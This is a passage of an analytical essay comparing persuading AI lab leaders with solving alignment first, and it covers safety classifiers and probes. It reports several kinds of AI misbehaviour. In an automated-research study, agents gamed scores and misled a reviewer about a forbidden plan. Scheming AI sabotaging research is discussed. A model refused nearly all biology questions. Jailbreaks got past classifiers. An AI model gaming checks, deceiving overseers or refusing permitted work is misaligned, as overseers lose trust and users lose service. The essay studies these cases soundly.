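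Replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced computation the most. As Claude processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation because Claude has already calculated the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

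The final system needs a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads questions and answers together. If the first published version added 23.7 percent to computing needs and that classifier added 50 percent more than that, the final system adds about 0.9 percent, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. The company measured the 0.05 percent refusal rate in December 2025 through a shadow deployment, in which a new system judges real traffic without controlling what users see.

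Anthropic did most of these tests itself. Experts working outside its reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. But the company kept using the safeguard, and according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers now check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's safety policy helped create the demand for a better defence. When the company launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, it expected that its next model might need stronger protection under the policy. Its researchers therefore knew roughly when the company would want a better defence, and they had one nearly ready.

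### From Anthropic to Google

Anthropic's own researchers invented constitutional classifiers, so they could test the technique on the company's models and ask colleagues for help. A harder test is whether a company will adopt a technique from another organisation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a case at Google DeepMind, where researchers adapted probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

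Linear probes came from academia, where Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them in 2016. The DeepMind team also built on Anthropic's classifiers and Anthropic's more recent work on probes. One design the team tested takes a moving average of a probe's scores, an idea from Anthropic's work.

Existing probes weren't good enough for Gemini because those trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. The failures were partly due to some probes averaging their scores over the whole prompt, so a few dangerous lines in a long document made little difference to the result. The DeepMind team designed probes that use the highest-scoring part of the prompt instead.

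The best new probes performed about as well as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, which used the larger model only for the 8 percent of prompts where the probe's results were least certain, did better still, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers prioritized avoiding false alarms on harmless prompts, consistent with Nanda's point about side effects. A probe also avoids the worst problem with Golden Rule Gemini because it reads the model's calculations without changing them.

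Kramár and colleagues report that their findings have informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that safety techniques can move between rival labs. It doesn't show that Google depended on Anthropic, since DeepMind had its own interpretability researchers, who knew about probes and might have tried them anyway. They also had to do a lot of new work to get the technique ready for Gemini, which an outsider without access to the model could hardly have done.

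The new probes don't stop a determined attacker who keeps changing tactics, and they address only people's misuse of a model. A similar probe might one day help detect a model that is deceiving its developers, but researchers would first need reliable examples of deception to train it on, and those are harder to get than examples of cyberattacks.

### Karnofsky's plan to export cheap safety

Holden Karnofsky thinks one of the best reasons for a safety-minded company to compete at the frontier is to develop techniques that other companies can copy. In July 2025, before Google published its work on probes, he told Wiblin that such a company could develop safeguards that are cheap, practical and compatible with being competitive. Other companies would then be more likely to use them, and would face some pressure to do so. He thinks small sacrifices can bring very large safety benefits. He also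 hopes that responsible companies will attract better staff, push rivals to behave well, and tell the world what they learn about powerful models.

Karnofsky compares this to Open Philanthropy's experience with farm animals. Many campaigners were trying to turn people vegan or hoped to ban factory farming. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy instead asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed after a small protest. He thinks companies have kept perhaps half or more of these promises. The campaigns worked because somebody had already found a standard that helped the animals and was affordable for companies. He wants people to find similar measures for AI, and thinks it would be a shame to ignore them while hoping for something better.

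The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophes. Many hens are better off even if only half of the companies keep their promises about eggs, but if only half of the AI companies use a safeguard against models that try to take over, the other half could still cause a disaster that kills everyone. Karnofsky replies that partial success still matters, because several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and fight a rogue one. That depends on the responsible companies having most of the computing power and the best models, and on their safeguards working. He accepts that the risk can't become really low unless governments make everyone follow the same rules.

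DeepMind's use of probes gives Karnofsky some support, since Anthropic published a technique and its drawbacks, and a competitor used some of the same ideas. It is less clear that such techniques have to come from a frontier lab. Academics invented the linear probe, and ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team, proposed the safety policies that many labs later copied. Unlike them, Anthropic could use a month of real traffic to show that almost no honest users would notice the safeguard, which is valuable evidence for a busy manager at another company.

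Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he isn't neutral. His critics think Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it, and they could accept everything he says about exporting safety techniques and still object. A classifier that adds 1 percent overhead is worth sharing, but it would have to prevent a lot of harm to make up for losing even a few months to solve alignment.

### Would a company pay for an expensive technique?

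The safety techniques companies have adopted have mostly been cheap, useful to customers, or both. RLHF made chatbots more popular, and classifiers and probes help companies release powerful models without a scandal. These cases are weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a method that slows a model down to prevent a danger its developers have never seen.

Companies do sometimes accept large increases in computing power for safety. If the classifiers for Opus 4 needed about as much computing power as the version Anthropic had published three months earlier, the increase was more than twice the 10 percent that Ruthenis thought the industry might refuse. The comparison is imperfect because his figure was for training a model and Anthropic's was for running one. Anthropic is also the lab most likely to accept such an increase for safety, and its researchers were already working on making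 the classifiers more efficient. Still, the episode suggests that a 10 percent increase wouldn't by itself make adoption hopeless.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an even better example. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable version of Claude, because its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35 percent of the tasks.

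Anthropic improved the classifier over the following weeks, and in August its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut these interruptions by about 85 percent. Professional biologists still couldn't use the model for much of their research. Anthropic had knowingly annoyed an important group of customers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

The company explained that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Blocking biology requests let everyone else use Fable 5 immediately, so the safeguard was a large burden compared with having none but a small one compared with a delay. The inventor of a burdensome technique should therefore look for a company that can't release its model without it. Customers, regulators or the company's own safety policy can create that situation, and a weaker policy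 makes it less likely.

Nanda answers worries about commercial motives differently. He told 80,000 Hours that safety work is probably bad if it doesn't improve a model's capabilities, because safety research aims to make models do what people want, and customers want that too. He thinks researchers should ask whether a technique helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general, and shouldn't reject it just because it also improves the product.

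He doesn't conclude that companies will solve the problem unaided. When a safety problem becomes urgent, engineers usually add more examples of good behaviour to the fine-tuning data, which often works. He doesn't expect it to work for deception, because a deceptive model could learn to behave well on the new examples and still deceive people elsewhere. Nobody will have much patience for a less proven method when a launch is waiting, so he wants researchers to have alternatives ready beforehand.

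A company can also choose the wrong method even when a better one is available. Shah said in 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that humanity has to know how to align AI, and the managers of the labs also have to pick the right methods and have the practical knowledge to use them properly. If a cheaper method appears to work in ordinary testing, a manager who has never worried about deception has no reason to pay for a better one.

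This means the solve-first strategy still requires persuasion, since Nanda's first criterion includes whether the people in charge care about the problem. Researchers can reduce the need for persuasion by reducing a technique's drawbacks. Anthropic, for example, cut the extra computing power its classifiers use from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent in 11 months. But some drawbacks can't be removed. If a model is safer because it knows less about biology or learns more slowly, some of the lost performance is what makes it safer, so a company's leaders will have to believe in the danger before they accept the loss.

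## How the strategies compare when time is short

Leaders who already believe in a danger are more willing to devote resources to a safety method. With enough time, a movement could both persuade leaders and do the research, in either order. People who expect dangerous AI soon may not have time for both. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, says AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a frontier lab by 2027, and that the small number of detailed public plans for that case is concerning.

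### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a campaign has to pass the four steps of contact, belief, decision and survival, while a research programme has to find a solution in time and get the leading lab to adopt it. The figures below are illustrative, including the 0.6 for adoption, which is RHollerith's guess.

| Strategy | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.6 (contact) × 0.3 (belief) × 0.4 (decision) × 0.5 (survival) | 0.036 |
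| Solving alignment first | 0.1 (solution in time) × 0.6 (adoption) | 0.06 |
| Engagement, with belief doubled | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.072 |

Solving alignment first beats engagement unless the belief figure is above 0.5. Engagement also comes out ahead if the chance of adoption is 0.2, as Larsen and colleagues guessed for single precautions, because the figure for solving alignment first then falls to 0.02. Nobody has data good enough to rule out any of these values.

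The figure for the belief step depends on which belief a campaigner wants to change. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as writing that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, so nobody needs to convince them of it. If the belief step were certain to succeed, engagement would have a 12 percent chance of working, and any failure after contact would happen because the executive didn't decide to act or the decision didn't last. But the belief that stops an executive from slowing down may be about rivals, and the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of debate provide little evidence of how often a conversation changes that belief.

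### What a year of delay is worth

The two results in the table are probabilities of different outcomes. The chance that a company makes a different decision and keeps to it, for example by delaying a model for a year, is 0.036, and the chance that the leading lab uses a method that makes its AI safe is 0.06. A delay leaves the danger in place, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

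If a year's delay raised the chance of finding a solution from 0.10 to 0.15, and the chance of adopting a solution stayed at 0.6, the chance of an adopted solution would rise from 0.06 to 0.09. A successful campaign would therefore add 0.03 to that chance, and a campaign with a 0.036 chance of success would add about 0.001 on average.

That is much smaller than 0.06, but the 0.06 is the contribution of the whole research field. Divided equally among the 300 researchers in Larsen and colleagues' example, it comes to 0.0002 each. A campaign also contributes about 0.0002 per person if it has a staff of five, or about 0.0001 if it has a staff of ten. With these inputs, a person's talents probably matter more than the choice of strategy.

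The conversion overstates what both strategies achieve. When one company delays for a year, the field gains a full year only if its rivals wait too. Similarly, a solution that only one company adopts doesn't make its rivals' models safe. The extra year also doesn't help if the missing theory needs another twenty years of work.

Short timelines hurt slow versions of both strategies. Holden Karnofsky took four years to change his mind about AI risk, and Orthogonal would have to finish its mathematics before it approached a lab. Someone who expects a crisis in two years should put more weight on advisers executives already trust and on methods that are nearly ready for engineers to use.

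### How each strategy improves the other's odds

The table also treats the strategies as separate, although success in one changes the numbers in the other. Researchers who talk to a lab's engineers while developing a method learn which side effects would stop the lab from using it. If this raises the chance of adoption from 0.6 to 0.8, the estimate for solving alignment first rises from 0.06 to 0.08, even if no chief executive is persuaded to stop anything.

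Research can in turn help persuade leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics wanted real demonstrations more than theory, and an attack helped to convince Dario Amodei. If a good experiment raises the belief figure from 0.3 to 0.45, the figure for engagement rises from 0.036 to 0.054. Even research that fails to solve the problem can give leaders evidence that it is harder than they thought.

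A delay in turn gives researchers more time to produce both the method and the evidence. Suppose a campaign wins a short delay that raises the chance of a solution from 0.10 to 0.12, and contact with engineers raises the chance of adoption to 0.75. The chance that a solution is found and adopted is then 0.09, 50% higher than before.

The strategies can also hinder each other. An alignment method that partly works may reassure a board that was about to approve a delay. If a campaigner publicly attacks a lab, the lab may withdraw the access a researcher needs to test a method there. These effects are easy to overlook because researchers and campaigners often work for different organisations and count only their own results.

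### What a company is willing to pay

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) argues that the best plan depends on how much political will there is to deal with the danger. In Plan A, governments make a strong international agreement to slow down. In Plan B, the US government treats giving American companies more time as a national security priority. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use much of its lead on safety. In Plan D, the company doesn't take misalignment very seriously, but a small group of its employees does.

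These cases suggest different work for campaigners and researchers.

| Situation | Useful persuasion | Useful research |
|---|---|---|
| A: international agreement | Keeping governments in the agreement | Ambitious work that takes years, including theory |
| B: US government buys time | Getting officials to spend the time on safety | Large projects that need public money or security |
| C: leading company will spend its lead | Helping its leaders decide when to slow down | Costly methods with strong evidence |
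| D: a few worried employees | Finding such employees and supporting them | Cheap methods that don't disturb other teams |

Buck Shlegeris examined the bleakest of these situations earlier that year in *Ten people on the inside*. He contrasted it with the situation at a much more careful company, which would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment. He doubted that companies would meet that standard under competitive pressure and worried that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a big lead.

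In Shlegeris's scenario, ten people at a rushed company are really concerned about misalignment, but the company only pays lip service to it. They have little political capital, so all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their proposals must be cheap and very easy for colleagues to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes someone else's job harder. Shlegeris still thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk.

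He imagines the ten with 3 percent of the company's computing power, which commenters thought was far too much. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind started from 1 percent, assuming the ten were 1 percent of the staff, then lowered it to perhaps 0.3 percent because their work would be less useful to the company than other people's. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which is plausible because that promise covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023.

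Shah's bigger objection was that almost anything useful the ten did would affect other people's work. Even getting information means bothering other people. He allowed for a few exceptions and thought useful safety work was possible with 0.3 percent of the computing power, so he was mainly disputing how much the ten could do, rather than whether they should be there. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, so Beth Barnes's doubt about how many researchers have it applies here too.

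Shlegeris recommends that outsiders do "exportable" research, which the ten can bring into their company. The best division of labour depends on who is ahead. If one irresponsible company leads, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research the leader can use over making their own models safer. If several companies are level, the worried staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research for general use to others.

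Shlegeris's scenario also affects the advice to resign in protest. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where one more person matters less because many others would already be trying to introduce reasonable safety techniques. Commenters pointed out that the company may not let the ten employees in his scenario stay. Its managers could decide that people worried about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 makes that worry more concrete, whichever side's account of the dismissals is right.

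Real companies move between rows of the table. OpenAI behaved much like the company in Plan D when its managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, yet in 2026 it paused training twice. Anthropic has come closer to Plan C by postponing one model and blocking almost all biology questions to another, although six weeks is a small part of what a serious effort might need. Persuasion may therefore be most valuable when it moves a company up a row, because more kinds of research then become usable. The first task Shlegeris lists for his ten people is to build concrete evidence of risk, which might move a company up in this way. But one commenter warned that an irresponsible company might stop them from publishing it. Such a company might also distrust evidence from outside.

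### When AI systems do the alignment research

In all these comparisons, people do the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in April 2025 that we shouldn't judge how hard alignment is on that assumption. People are slow and scarce, and if AI speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on human labour, safety will probably fall behind. He would therefore aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it could help with the remaining alignment work.

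Carlsmith groups the ways this could fail:

- *Evaluation.* People may be unable to tell good research from bad, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive them.
- *Scheming.* An AI that secretly seeks power may sabotage the research or hold back its best work.
- *Resources.* There may be too little time, data, computing power, staff or plain effort.

Research at the level of the best human experts might also not be enough, however much of it there is. Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are easier to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a score, which is easy to check. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a fairly good record of judging results. He worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety plan makes sense, because people can often only think and argue about it.

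### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the easiest part of this plan. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model.

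An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote up a method before knowing how well it would work. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raised a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 was perfect, the method scored 0.5. The program combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model's result on even one of them got zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

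Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a test in which one AI leads another through invented scenarios over several turns, the trained models did better on almost every kind of failure.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, against 20 percent for the human proposals. The human figure is an average, though, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The researchers also had one attempt each and couldn't learn from the results, while the agents' figure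 is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

The methods may have had a real alignment tax. The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. But if training had no real effect, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand, the same as getting ten tails in a row. A product manager would want a much larger test before adopting any of these methods.

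Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a lab would need. They asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent. This is an impressive result, but the agent was working to improve its score on the same audit used to measure the result, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

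### What the study leaves untested

Of the items on Carlsmith's list, the study is most encouraging about evaluation, but Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures that are easy to score. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research, that some dangerous failures have no benchmark, and that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. They also gave the later version a more modest title, which drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures.

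Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why success on measurable tasks may not be enough. A lab that wants to release a new model has to combine many results into one judgement of whether the model is safe, and nobody can test that judgement by releasing a dangerous model. AI systems doing this research, if trained to win human approval, will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Results from copies of the same model may also share the same hidden error.

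Suppose a lab has three tests, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly showing that a model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three rest on one false assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think shared errors like these could lead a lab to confidently release a misaligned model, even if no AI tried to sabotage the work.

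The study is less reassuring about scheming. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had only resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best depended on cheating. However, the agents did not try hard to hide what they did, and often revealed it in their written reasoning. A more capable model with a reason to deceive its developers might leave no such record.

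Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so a single run of five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips that trained the small model. Harder problems may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and each experiment would then take far longer than half an hour.

### Why outsiders would need the labs

Outsiders can still do some automated safety research. Anthropic published the software behind its experiment, and a nonprofit could run it with a commercially available model. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already released a similar tool for correcting safety failures. But outsiders could not have repeated the test on the early version of Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had it. They also depend on the companies for the AI models that do the research, and a safeguard like the one Anthropic hid in Claude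 Fable 5 could mistake a safety researcher for a rival developer.

The AI model most useful for doing alignment research may be one the public can't use yet, and the model most in need of testing may be its successor. In that case, a lab would decide who can work with either model and how much computing power alignment research gets, so solving alignment first would depend on the companies.

The invented numbers can show how this affects the choice. Suppose the chance of finding a solution in time is 10 percent if outsiders work without a lab's help, and 30 percent if the leading lab devotes its best models and plenty of computing power to the problem. If there is a 30 percent chance that the lab will do so, the overall chance of finding a solution is 16 percent. With a 60 percent chance that a solution is adopted once found, the chance of an adopted solution is 9.6 percent. A campaign that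 raised the lab's chance of helping to 60 percent would raise the chance of an adopted solution to 13.2 percent. Both figures measure the chance of an adopted solution, so persuasion and research can be compared directly here.

When time is short, a campaigner would need to ask AI companies for different things. Larsen and colleagues wanted labs to delay AGI so that human researchers could catch up. A campaigner now might ask for a fixed share of computing power for automated safety research, or for access to unreleased models. A company can easily promise such resources without delivering them, as the Superalignment team's experience shows. A useful promise would state the quantity, the delivery date and who will check that the company kept it.

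Short delays could become more valuable too. If Anthropic used a new model for safety research during its 14-day wait, it could do five consecutive 60-hour runs like the one on Opus 4.8. A human team might spend those two weeks setting up one experiment. The benefit would be much smaller for conceptual work, where a person still has to read the argument and decide whether it holds.

Automation also speeds up the research that creates the danger, as METR found at Anthropic, and progress in capabilities is easier to measure than progress in alignment. Carlsmith therefore doesn't see automated research as a replacement for restraint. Even if the automation succeeds, he writes, "extra time remains extremely valuable."

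More ideas may not solve a particular lab's main problem either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding alignment back. But if Shah is right that DeepMind already has more ideas than it can put into Gemini, a thousand more methods would mostly add to the backlog, and someone would still have to persuade managers to use any of them.
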